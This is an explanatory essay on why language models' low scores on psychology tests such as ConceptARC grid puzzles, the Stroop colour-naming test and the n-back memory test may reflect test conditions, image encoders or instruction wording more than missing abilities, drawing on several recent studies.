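# What Failed Psychology Tests Show About the Capabilities of Language Models

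## Why a low score does not settle what a model can do

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training, it can answer questions, hold a conversation or work through a problem in writing. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Researchers often give the models tests that psychologists designed for people, including tests of memory, attention, reasoning by analogy and understanding what somebody else believes. A model sometimes does badly because it lacks the ability being tested, but a low score can also have other causes, and much research now tries to find out which cause was at work in a given case.

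How well OpenAI's o3 did on the ConceptARC puzzles depended heavily on how the puzzles were presented. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and leave the rest. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave all 480 puzzles to o3, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken. When the grids came as images, o3 produced the right answer for 5.6% of the puzzles, while people, who also saw images, managed 73%. When the researchers typed out the same grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour, o3 scored 77.1%, so its low score on images did not show that it was unable to find abstract rules.

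There are two possible explanations for o3's 5.6%. It may have failed to find the rules when working from pictures, or it may have found many of them but been unable to read the grids well enough to apply them. Beger and colleagues have evidence for the second explanation. The models they tested often got the size of the grid wrong, and since only an exactly correct output grid earned a point, one miscounted row was enough to lose the puzzle. The researchers also asked the models to state each rule in words, and a substantial share of the rules written from images were the intended ones. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) provides similar evidence by separating errors in perception from errors in reasoning. On Bongard-LOGO, where the solver looks for the rule that divides two sets of line drawings, it traced 32 of 38 errors to perception and 6 to reasoning.

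Psychologists call the ability that a test is supposed to measure the *construct*, which here is finding and applying an abstract rule. *Performance* is what a system does on a given test on a given occasion, and *capability* is what it can do under fair testing conditions (psychologists and linguists usually say "competence"). An *auxiliary task demand* is something the test requires that is not part of the construct, such as judging from a picture how many rows a grid has. A *confound* is a factor that varies along with the one of interest, so that a result has more than one possible explanation. The usual remedy is a *controlled ablation*, which repeats the test with one factor removed or changed and everything else held fixed.

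Switching from images to digits is not quite a clean ablation, because digits have an order that colours lack. On the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from text, gave a rule that sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and deleted the first two. The rule fitted the examples but had nothing to do with top or bottom. Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the study, reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that when the models got a grid right, they had stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The text score therefore probably overstates the models' ability somewhat, while the image score badly understates it.

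### From grammar to machines

The distinction between what a system can do and what it does on a particular occasion comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Fluent speakers make false starts, change plan mid-sentence and slip up, so a linguist who treated everything they said as grammatical would write down the wrong grammar. Chomsky gives the example "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up", which is grammatical but awkward, and becomes easy to follow when "up" is moved next to "called". He attributed the awkwardness of such sentences to memory limits, intonation and style, which lie outside grammar.

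When Chomsky distinguished competence from performance, he could take for granted that English speakers know English. Researchers testing a chimpanzee, an infant or a language model can't assume it has a given ability, because that is what they are trying to find out. Those who study animals and small children have therefore had to turn the distinction into an experimental method.

Elephants, for example, had done poorly on tests of insight, the sudden solution of a problem without trial and error. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) began with a standard test, putting fruit out of reach of three zoo elephants and giving them bamboo sticks. None reached for the fruit with a stick, though they scratched themselves with the sticks and hit the walls. The researchers then hung fruit overhead in the yard and added something large to stand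 on. For six sessions the young male, Kandula, did not use his plastic cube to get food. In the seventh he rolled it under the fruit, put his front feet on it and reached the food. Later he fetched the cube from a passage where he could not see it on entering the yard, and when the researchers replaced it with a tractor tyre, he used the tyre.

Their explanation is that an elephant finds food by smell and touch with the tip of its trunk, and that gripping a stick curls the tip back and shuts off both senses. If so, an elephant using a stick would have lost the use of its main sense organ for food while looking for food. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the cause, because nobody varied how much the trunk could feel while keeping everything else the same. Also, the two females never moved the tub they had been given. Still, one clear success is enough to refute a general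 claim that elephants cannot solve such problems, whatever the reason for the earlier failures.

Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that the study of AI needed the same habits. He wrote mainly about image-recognition networks, which at the time made odd mistakes, such as confidently labeling a patch of meaningless stripes "crossword puzzle". But such a network has to pick from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "stripes". When Firestone and a colleague had people choose from the same sort of list, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it accounts for such constraints.

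He was equally clear that making allowances can confirm a limit. Chimpanzees that grow up around people do not learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because signing does not require a vocal tract, his failure was much stronger evidence of a limit than the failure to speak.

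### What it takes to have a capability

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. Conditions are fair when the mechanisms behind the ability can operate without interference from auxiliary factors. The paper also excludes luck, as when the right answers on a test happen to be very common words. This definition of competence is thinner than Chomsky's, which treats competence as a kind of knowledge, so it avoids the objection one might raise that speaking of what a language model knows begs the question.

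This definition only works if the tester has decided beforehand what belongs to the ability. In a test of abstract reasoning, for example, reading the grid doesn't count if the tester wants to know whether o3 can infer rules, so misread grids interfere with the measurement. But if the tester wants to know whether o3 could steer a machine using camera images, reading is part of the ability and 5.6% is the relevant figure.

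Philosophers have long analysed human ability in terms of trying: a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. For language models, trying can be replaced by output that is best explained as directed at the task, which does not require intentions. A model can then do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt wording or software setting, it reliably succeeds across many questions whenever its output is directed at that task. Researchers can check whether output is directed at a task from the model's answers alone. If a model is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model that a user has told to reply 57 no matter what will get the original sum right but fail this check, so its right answer is no evidence that it can add.

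The same check applies to wrong answers. A wrong answer from a model that was doing some other task tells us little about the task the tester had in mind, so on this account the tester should set it aside and look at the rest. Because a defender could use this rule to excuse any model by declaring each of its failures a non-attempt, the tester must fix the check for attempts in advance and trust the result less as more answers are discarded. Because of the word "some" in the definition, failure under one set of conditions also does not rule out success under others. Ruling it out would require testing all possible conditions, which nobody can do, so in practice the verdict on an ability is a matter of probability.

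### How a test reaches a model

The conditions worth varying depend on how the test gets into the model. With text, software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a number for each. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models then use a design called the Transformer. Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that this design represents each word in light of its context and keeps track of word order. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a candidate for the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

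A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, has an image encoder that typically cuts the picture into patches and converts them into vectors for the language model to process alongside the words. In the text version of the grid puzzles, each cell is given as an explicit symbol, such as 0 for black, 1 for blue or 2 for red. In the image version, the encoder has to preserve each cell's colour, row and column. If it loses any of this information, the model cannot recover it by reasoning about the encoded picture.

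Two more settings matter a great deal. The Transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, so a model that must answer at once has to do all its work in very few steps. If it may write out intermediate steps first (a "reasoning mode" does this by default), it gets more computation and also a record of partial results to draw on, much like a student with pencil and paper. And some systems let the model write a program, run it and read the output. Beger and colleagues varied both settings for o3. The percentages below are puzzles solved:

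| Grids given as | Low reasoning effort | Medium effort | Low effort, with Python | Medium effort, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 68.3 | 77.1 | 67.9 | 75.6 |
| Images | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 29.2 |

When o3 could not run code, more reasoning raised its score by about nine points with digits but not at all with images. Access to the programming language Python did not help with digits but helped a lot with images, where the models often used image-processing libraries to make up for their trouble with the grids. Once o3 had Python, more reasoning raised its image score by about eleven points, perhaps because the extra effort went mostly into running more code. These results are roughly what one would expect if o3's main problem with images was reading them. That doesn't explain everything, since even with Python o3 remained far below its text score, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and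 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the gain on images was under two points. Each figure also rests on a single attempt per puzzle. Because o3 with Python is a different system from o3 alone, a statement about what "o3" can do should specify which one it is about.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily excuse people's failures (the student knew the material but was nervous) but seldom excuse those of language models. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a capable model fail.

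The most familiar reason a capable model scores low is an auxiliary task demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank showed that asking a model to judge a sentence's grammar can hide a sensitivity to grammar that its word probabilities reveal. Millière and Rathkopf's other example is a comparison in which people got more help than models. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test items. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Without the examples, the models had to work out what the experimenter wanted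 as well as do the grammar.

Even when a task includes nothing extraneous, a model can fail because limits on computation at test time keep it from doing enough work on the problem. Millière and Rathkopf demonstrate this with an experimental model that can run its internal calculation for more or fewer rounds before it answers, without writing anything down. They gave it a sentence about somebody who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and has to buy larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars". After more rounds the same model favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Only the number of rounds had changed. A single sentence is little evidence of how common the effect is, but plenty of other evidence supports their broader point, such as the gains on hard mathematics questions when reasoning models may write for longer.

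The remaining kind, mechanistic interference, happens inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small Transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network memorised the sums in its training data and also developed a general method that works for any sum. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed them. During that period, its answers looked much like those of a network with no general method, and the researchers could tell the difference only by examining its internal workings.

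One could object that an ability the rest of the system keeps overriding is just a fragile ability. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the general method is a separable mechanism that works when isolated. That is a fair answer about what the network has learned, but it fits less well with their own definition, because a tester can arrange fair testing conditions, and no rewording of the question would have removed the memorised sums. Interference is also the hardest of the three explanations for a low score to check. A tester can check the other two by adding examples to a prompt or allowing more computation, but checking for interference requires examining the model's internals.

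### How far one failure should move an opinion

All this can be put in numbers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let A stand for "the model has the ability" and F for "the model failed the test". Then:

P(A given F) = P(F given A) × P(A) / [P(F given A) × P(A) + P(F given not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose that before the test the ability seems as likely as not, so P(A) is 0.5, and that a model without the ability fails 95% of the time, the other 5% being lucky guesses and shortcuts. What the failure means now depends entirely on how often *able* models fail. If the test is a good one and they fail only 5% of the time, the probability that this model has the ability falls to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.475), which is 5%. The failure has nearly settled the matter. If the test contains some obstacle that makes able models fail 60% of the time, the result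 is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.475), or about 39%. The score is the same in both cases, and in the second it has barely moved the opinion that the tester started with. (Somebody who began at 80% would still be at about 72%.)

These figures are invented, and for most psychological tests nobody knows how often a capable language model would fail. People who conclude from a low score that a model lacks an ability are in effect assuming that capable models rarely fail, usually because human adults rarely do.

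A longer test does not help much either, because an obstacle such as an unreadable image tends to affect every item alike. If 60% of able models cannot read the grids, a model that fails a hundred puzzles is hardly more likely to lack the ability than one that fails the first, and the probability that it has the ability stays close to 39%. If failures were independent, five in a row on the obstructed test would lower that probability from 50% to about 9%. A different test helps far more. Suppose the model at 39% is tested again with the obstacle removed, so that able models fail only 5% of the time and the cause of the first failure does not affect the second result. Another failure lowers the probability to 3%, and a pass raises it to 92%.

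## The Stroop test: naming ink colours in an image full of words

In the Stroop test, people see colour words printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. An item is *congruent* when the word and ink match, such as RED in red ink, and *incongruent* when they differ, such as RED in blue ink. People name the ink colour more slowly on incongruent items and make somewhat more mistakes, because reading is the stronger habit. Psychologists therefore use the test to measure executive control, which here means holding back a habitual response in order to follow the instructions.

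Vision-language models have also had far more practice at reading words than at naming colours, so the test looks suitable for them too. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) reported in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that leading models failed it as the lists of words grew longer. PNAS Nexus published the full study in June 2026. The researchers conclude that Transformers lack executive control, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The image encoder might pass on the words more strongly than the colours, or the model might interpret the instruction differently from the tester.

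### Long lists of coloured words

The main experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received an image of a word list and an instruction either to read the words or to name their colours. The lists held one to forty words and came in five kinds, according to Dolan's (2026) *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, an article based on an interview with Patel. Three kinds used colour words, which were all congruent, all incongruent or a mix of the two. The other two kinds used neutral office words or strings of the letter X, which the researchers had matched in length to the colour words, according to heise's *Stroop effect*.

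When every word was incongruent, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty, according to PNAS Nexus' news release, *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude's accuracy fell more slowly but was down to 24% at forty words. For lists of twenty, TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives 22% for GPT-4o and 76% for Claude. Both models could still read the words almost perfectly, according to the study's abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reprints. People keep naming about 95% of the colours correctly in sessions of up to an hour.

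The models scored even lower on mixed lists, where they got almost none of the incongruent words right. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two sets of results. Dolan reports that GPT-4o scored 1% on incongruent lists of twenty and forty words and that Claude scored 10% on lists of forty. These figures contradict the journal's and probably come from the mixed lists.

A score near zero is more informative than a score of 15%. A model guessing among five colours would be right about a fifth of the time, so a model that gets almost nothing right must be consistently giving some wrong answer, most likely the printed word. A model that gave the printed words in a mixed list would get every congruent word right and every incongruent word wrong. The 15% is harder to interpret, since it may not be far from what guessing would produce. An early summary of the study, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in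 *Supplementary Materials*, described accuracy on incongruent words as falling "toward chance levels", while the 2026 abstract describes a near-total collapse.

In September 2025 the researchers repeated the test on a smaller sample with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found only "slight" improvements, as quoted by TechRadar. The original result is therefore less likely to be specific to two older models, although a small sample cannot show precisely how much had changed.

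The researchers also have some evidence that the models could identify the test. In January 2025 they sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten incongruent words with no instructions. Claude identified the Stroop test and listed each word with a colour, but got only seven of the ten colours right. This was a single conversation, and the three mistakes could have come from a failure to suppress reading or from trouble seeing the colours.

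### The case for a missing mechanism

Patel and his colleagues start from a common description of human attention as three overlapping systems. Alerting keeps a person ready, orienting directs attention to a place or object, and executive control resolves conflicts between competing responses. In a transformer, attention is a calculation. For each token, the model assigns a weight to every token it can see, then combines their information in proportion to the weights. Patel told Dolan that this can only reduce the influence of a printed word, whereas a person's goal can give the ink priority from the outset and inhibit reading. If a model never fully suppresses the words, a longer list gives them more chances to cause errors, which would explain why accuracy depends on length.

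One step in this argument is weak. Attention weights select among positions in the input, but a word and its ink colour occupy the same position. The model separates them with other learned operations, which keep some features of a vector and drop the rest, and nothing in the Transformer design prevents those operations from dropping the word completely. The experiment also can't show whether the design is responsible, because every model in it was a Transformer. The researchers varied the lists, so their results show which lists are hard for the models but not why.

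"We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," Patel told Dolan. He expects that models could handle longer lists with more training data, but he would regard this as control learned for one task through exposure, not the general control that people have. This position is coherent, but the Stroop test alone can hardly test it. If failures count as evidence that control is missing and successes are put down to practice, no score could count against the claim. Researchers would have to use unfamiliar tasks with the same kind of conflict, and Patel notes that few tasks set such a strong habit against the instruction.

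### What the strings of X rule out

The models named the colours of the X strings almost perfectly, so something about readable words caused their failures. The X strings were a good control. If GPT-4o had been unable to tell the colours apart, or if the lettering had been too small, it would have failed on XXXX as well. It would also have failed if it had been losing its place in the list, since rows of near-identical strings are, if anything, easier to get lost in than rows of different words.

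The congruent lists are much less informative, because a model could get full marks on them by reading the words and ignoring the ink. Psychologists have long had this problem with people, which is one reason they use a neutral baseline. Spinelli and Lupker (2026), in *Focusing on conflict in item-specific adaptive control*, define Stroop interference as slower or less accurate responses to incongruent words than to neutral items such as XXXX. They count the help that people get from congruent words separately, as facilitation. A large gap between a model's congruent and incongruent scores may therefore come partly from points it earned by reading the words.

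According to heise, accuracy dropped at forty words even on the congruent lists. This is puzzling, because a model that can read forty words almost perfectly and has fallen back on reading should get those lists right. Perhaps the models sometimes named the ink instead and got it wrong, or skipped words.

The X control cannot distinguish weak executive control from an image encoder that favours words. Replacing words such as RED with XXX raised the score, as both explanations predict. If the encoder delivers both the word and the ink clearly but the language model fails to hold back the word, the replacement removes that difficulty. If the encoder delivers a strong signal for the word and a faint one for the ink, the replacement removes the strong signal.

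The results for the office words are also consistent with both explanations. Heise reports that the models were completely correct only on the X strings, so ordinary words seem to have caused some errors too. But people are also slower to name the colour of a word like "house" than of a row of Xs. A readable word could compete for control of the response even if it names no colour, and it could just as well displace information about the ink colour inside an encoder.

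### An encoder that favours words

One way to separate these explanations is to test an image encoder by itself. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, did this with CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions and which other developers have built into vision-language models. CLIP turns an image I into a vector f(I) and a caption T into a vector g(T), and then measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

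similarity(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ × ‖g(T)‖)

The researchers made 100 images, each showing one of ten colour words in one of ten inks. They compared each image with ten captions, each saying the text was written in a different colour, and took the caption most similar to the image as CLIP's answer. CLIP got the ink right for all ten images where the word and ink matched, but for only 18 of the 90 (20%) where they didn't. When the captions named the written word instead, it was right for 88 of those 90. SigLIP-2, a newer encoder from Google, did worse on the ink, at about 6%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. Making the letters bolder or thinner changed little, and CLIP did no better on a set of more than 23,000 images with varied backgrounds and brightness.

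CLIP has no conversation to follow or list to get through, so losing track of a goal partway cannot explain its preference for words. When the researchers scrambled the letters into strings like GRIV and BLIR, CLIP's answer matched the ink about 78% of the time. In another 10% of cases, the string resembled the name of its own ink colour, so the answer matched both. Patel and his colleagues found much the same pattern with their strings of X, but nobody would expect CLIP to exercise executive control.

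In a further control, the researchers printed the made-up word "zarp" in each of the ten inks and added zarp to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose zarp every time. This suggests that a printed word can override the ink colour even if it doesn't name a colour, as long as it is one of the available answers. The scrambled strings probably interfered so little because none of them was on the list. The same may be true of XXXX, which no model would offer as the name of a colour.

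Teker and colleagues also edited the image vectors directly. They calculated an average pattern for each word and each ink colour, then subtracted one pattern from an image's vector and added another, for example replacing "red" with "blue". Editing the word moved the image closer to the new caption than to the old one in every case, but editing the ink did so in only 37% of cases. The word patterns were about twice as large as the ink patterns, and the ink patterns all pointed in fairly similar directions, which makes them hard to tell apart. The researchers acknowledge that their method may underestimate the ink if CLIP spreads colour information more widely than their averages capture.

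These results make the encoder a serious suspect, but they concern one summary vector per image. A vision-language model usually receives many vectors for the different patches of the picture, and may find colour information there that the summary obscures. The same study has good evidence of this from Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers showed it the same images with nine different wordings of the question. Here are six of them, leaving out the request for a one-word answer that came with each:

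| Wording | Ink named correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97 |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image." | 88 |
| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 58 |
| "State the ink color of the letters." | 37 |
| "Read the image and give only the ink color" | 31 |
| "Ink color only" | 24 |

Qwen2-VL's encoder processes the picture independently of the question, so it produced the same vectors whatever the wording. Since one wording led to 97% correct answers, those vectors must have contained the ink colour for nearly every image. The errors under the wording that scored 24% therefore arose later, in the language model. Language models often show such prompt sensitivity, meaning that their scores change when an instruction is reworded without changing the task, but a change from 24% to 97% is unusually large.

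The reason some wordings worked so much better is unclear. Teker and colleagues suggest that the successful ones were clearer and more narrowly targeted, but "Ink color only" did worst, and it is about as narrow as an instruction can be. With a longer instruction to ignore the written word, the score on incongruent images was 31%, against 60% with a shorter one that did not mention the word. They suspect that mentioning the word draws attention to it. This may be part of the explanation, but several wordings that never mentioned the word also did badly.

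In another part of the study, six vision-language models had to answer "What color is the word in this image?" When the word named a different colour from its ink, Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour, while LLaVA gave it 54% of the time. I would be wary of treating these figures as evidence of a limit. According to the study, the researchers chose the question because it could refer to either the ink or the colour the word names, but they counted only answers that included the ink colour as correct. A model that answers "red" when shown RED in blue ink has given a defensible answer.

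### The same conflict in plain text

Another way to take the encoder out of the test is to replace the picture with text. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) converted thirteen psychological tests into text and gave them to 54 language models with publicly released weights. Each item in their Stroop test stated a word and a colour label, and the model had to give the label and ignore the word. The researchers took the order of the items from the records of people who had taken the ordinary coloured version, and compared the models with 521 such people.

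The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent items to 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. Most of the models' errors were the expected kind, answering with the word instead of the colour. Models did this on 37.6% of incongruent items, compared with 4.2% for people. Because there was no image to encode, these mistakes must come from the language model itself or from how it interpreted the instruction.

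The effect was much weaker in the larger models. Over the whole panel, conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 32 percentage points more than it lowered people's. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), the extra loss was only about 4 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. Only three of the nine lost more accuracy than people did. The excess of word answers also shrank, to about 9 points. This counts against the idea that the Transformer design itself makes models unable to hold back a word, because the large and small models share that design. But nine models is a small sample, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable relation between size and interference when they fitted a trend across all 54.

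The small models' failures may have little to do with control. A model that misinterpreted the task as repeating the word would do well on congruent items and badly on incongruent ones, which is the pattern Hou and colleagues found. They checked whether their results held among models that scored above chance on the congruent items, as 51 of the 54 did. But as they point out, a model can score above chance on those items by reading the words.

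The conversion to text also changes the test. In the original, people have to name a colour despite the much more practised habit of reading. In the text version, both the right answer and the wrong one are written words, so the model mainly has to select the correct field. Nobody gave this version to people, so we don't know how much harder or easier they would have found it. The larger models' good scores do not contradict the collapse that Patel and his colleagues found on long lists, because the items here did not form a single crowded list of forty.

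### Larger models and second words

In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that human-like control can emerge simply from making networks larger, which is nearly the opposite of Patel's conclusion. They tested 47 vision-language models on 4,410 questions in which two pieces of information conflict. Besides the standard Stroop test, these included photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket marked "skateboard". The models did worse when the label and the picture disagreed, but larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

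The paper uses "computation" to mean the number of parameters. The same model was not given more time or allowed to write more reasoning steps, so the title is a little misleading. Larger models also often differ from smaller ones in their training data and image encoders, and any of these differences could explain the improvement. The study therefore shows that conflict is less of a problem for larger models, but it does not show why.

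In a harder version, the "squared" Stroop test, the answer options are themselves coloured words, and the right one is the option whose meaning matches the ink colour of the target (Luo, 2025). Guessing between two options gives a score of about 50%. Wang and colleagues found that small models scored at about that level on the hardest incongruent items, while larger ones scored below it. A model that does not understand the question can only guess, so one that scores below chance has picked up enough of the task for the misleading information to pull it toward a particular wrong answer. People show a similar dip when they are forced to answer too quickly to resolve the conflict. A model's score can therefore fall as its ability grows, which is a good reason to look at which wrong answers it gives as well as how many.

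*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested whether seeing one incongruent word, such as "red" in blue ink, helps a model name the ink colour of the next. People usually find an incongruent word easier when it follows another incongruent word than when it follows a congruent one, and many psychologists think this is because the first conflict strengthens cognitive control. Hu showed 13 vision-language models images with two coloured words and measured how much probability each model gave to the correct colour of the second. In 12 of them, the probability for an incongruent second word was higher when the first word was also incongruent. The exception was the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Both it and the 32-billion-parameter version named every colour correctly in all conditions, so the test was probably too easy for them.

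This may help to explain why mixed lists were so much harder than fully incongruent ones in Patel's experiment. In a fully incongruent list, each word follows another conflict, whereas many words in a mixed list follow a congruent word, for which reading and colour naming give the same answer. After a few congruent words, the model's previous answers look like a transcript of the list, and a system trained to continue patterns in text may keep reading the words. Nobody has tested this explanation on long lists, and Hu's images had only two words. Still, the adaptation in Hu's models is hard to reconcile with the 2026 abstract's claim that Transformers fail to increase control adaptively as interference rises.

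Hu also looked for the mechanism in InternVL 3.5, a model with about four billion parameters. One group of internal features was more active on an incongruent second word if the first had also been incongruent. When Hu set those features to zero, the model's rate of giving the word instead of the ink colour on incongruent second words rose from 17.5% to 59.2% after a congruent first word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% after an incongruent one. Performance on congruent words hardly changed. These features evidently help the model name the ink colour instead of the word, whether or not that counts as executive control.

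The evidence for a dedicated control mechanism is weaker than those numbers suggest. The features were active in many other contexts and had no clear interpretation, so removing them may have damaged a more general ability. Without them, the model sometimes gave "ink" as the second colour, which it had never done before. Hu also raises a simpler explanation for the adaptation effect, which is that an incongruent first word may just make the instruction clearer. If the first word is RED in red, reading the word and naming the ink give the same answer, so it doesn't help a model that is unsure which to do.

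### Whether running code avoids the task

TechRadar reports from the study that GPT-5, in its Thinking reasoning mode, can name every colour correctly by writing and running a short program that reads the colours from the image. Patel told Dolan that some models used code inconsistently but tended to solve the task perfectly when they did. He does not accept this as a pass. A person who got round the test, for example by blurring their vision until the words became unreadable, would also produce an invalid result. He says that using code and writing out reasoning steps are both ways of "papering over a deficiency".

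If the test is meant to measure the ability to hold back reading, Patel is right about code. A program that measures the colour of pixels never reads the words, so its success doesn't show how well the model would have held back from reading them. It does show that the model understood and retained the instruction, because a model that had forgotten to name colours would not write a program to find them. On the occasions when GPT-5 wrote such a program, forgetting the instruction cannot have been the problem.

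Written steps seem different from blurred vision because they leave the word in view. A model that writes "first word RED, ink blue" still has to name the ink, and it does so just after writing down the competing answer, which should, if anything, make the conflict worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something similar in the conversation without being told to, and it still got three colours wrong. Written steps do, however, let the model deal with the words one at a time, as people do when they move their eyes along a list.

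As with o3 and Python in the grid puzzles, whether to allow these aids depends on what the tester wants to know. To learn whether a network can suppress reading without help, the tester should switch off code and compare scores with and without written steps. Someone who needs an assistant to report the colours in an image should test it with all its tools.

### Controls still missing

With long lists, the model has to keep following the instruction through many conflicts and also extract many colours from one crowded image. Showing forty words one at a time, each in its own image but all within one conversation, would remove only the second difficulty. If accuracy still collapsed, crowding could not be the reason, whereas accuracy close to the level for short lists would make a failure to maintain the goal an unlikely explanation. This would also be closer to how people often take the test.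 In *An Exploratory Study of the Short‐Term Association of Resistance Training*, for instance, each item appeared alone for one second.

Another useful test would keep the length but remove the image, by giving the model a list of forty items in plain text. Hou and colleagues already have a text format, so this would be a small extension of their work. If performance collapsed on such a list, that would be much better evidence for Patel's account than the image results are, because an image encoder could not have caused the collapse.

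Accuracy at each position in the list would also help explain the errors. If a model names the first five ink colours of a forty-word list correctly and then starts reading the words instead, it is probably losing track of the instruction or copying the pattern of its own answers. If it gets the first word wrong, the problem began before either could happen. When a model's internals are accessible, researchers could also train a simple classifier to identify each word's ink colour from the encoder's output. If the classifier succeeds on images where the model fails, the colour information was available but the language model did not use it.

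The instructions need the same attention. Qwen2-VL's range from 24% to 97% came from images with a single word, and nobody knows how much rewording the instructions would change the scores on a list of forty words. People usually get more help than a one-line prompt. Participants in the resistance-training study were tested for colour blindness and had twelve practice trials with feedback, and *The multimodal neurophysiological assessment of immediate LiuZiJue* required 80% accuracy in practice before people could begin. A fair comparison would give models some worked examples, including incongruent ones, and perhaps repeat the instruction partway through the list.

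The newest commercial models that Patel and his colleagues tested date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Teker and colleagues used small, older models, and Hou and colleagues did not test commercial models. We therefore don't know whether the best models of 2026, when shown forty coloured words and not using code, still read the words instead of naming their ink colours, but a small experiment could answer this.

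## The n-back test: limited memory or a misunderstood instruction

A model that misunderstands the Stroop instruction can look like one that cannot suppress reading the word, and researchers could seldom tell the two apart in the Stroop studies. For the n-back test, they have found a way to identify which task a model is actually doing.

People taking the test see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter n places earlier. In 2-back, they compare the third letter with the first, the fourth with the second, and so on. They have to remember the last few letters and keep updating them, so psychologists use the test to measure working memory, the ability to hold a little information in mind and work with it. In the example below, "m" means a match and a dash means no match. The last row shows the answers of a model that mistakenly does 1-back, comparing each letter with the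 one just before it.

| Letter shown | k | t | k | k | r | k | r | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 2-back answers | – | – | m | – | – | m | m | – |
| Answers of a model doing 1-back | – | – | – | m | – | – | – | m |

Every answer in the last row is correct for 1-back. Scored as 2-back, the same answers miss all three matches and report two that do not exist, which would suggest a very poor memory.

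### The claim that GPT-3.5 has a limit of three

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave 1-back, 2-back and 3-back to GPT-3.5, the model that then ran ChatGPT. It received 50 sequences at each level. Each had 24 letters, of which 8 were matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would have been right two thirds of the time. To get round this, the researchers used a measure called d′:

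d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real matches that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it calls matches. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, while 69% hits with 31% false alarms gives about 1. Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the n at which its d′ drops to around 1. GPT-3.5 scored above 1 on every 1-back sequence and fell to about 1 at 3-back. People's scores also typically drop at 3-back, and the researchers concluded that the model's limit was "strikingly similar to that of humans".

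Some of their other results fit this conclusion poorly. When they told GPT-3.5 after each letter whether it had been right, its d′ was no longer reliably above 1 even at 2-back. By their own criterion, this would mean that feedback had reduced its memory capacity. Six smaller open models were not reliably above 1 even at 1-back, which suggests that they had not understood the task, since it is unlikely that they could not remember one letter. The instruction was also garbled. It asked for an "m" when a letter was "the same as the previous two letter(s) ago", and the basic version included no worked examples. Another version asked for step-by-step reasoning only after the answer, so the reasoning could not help with that letter.

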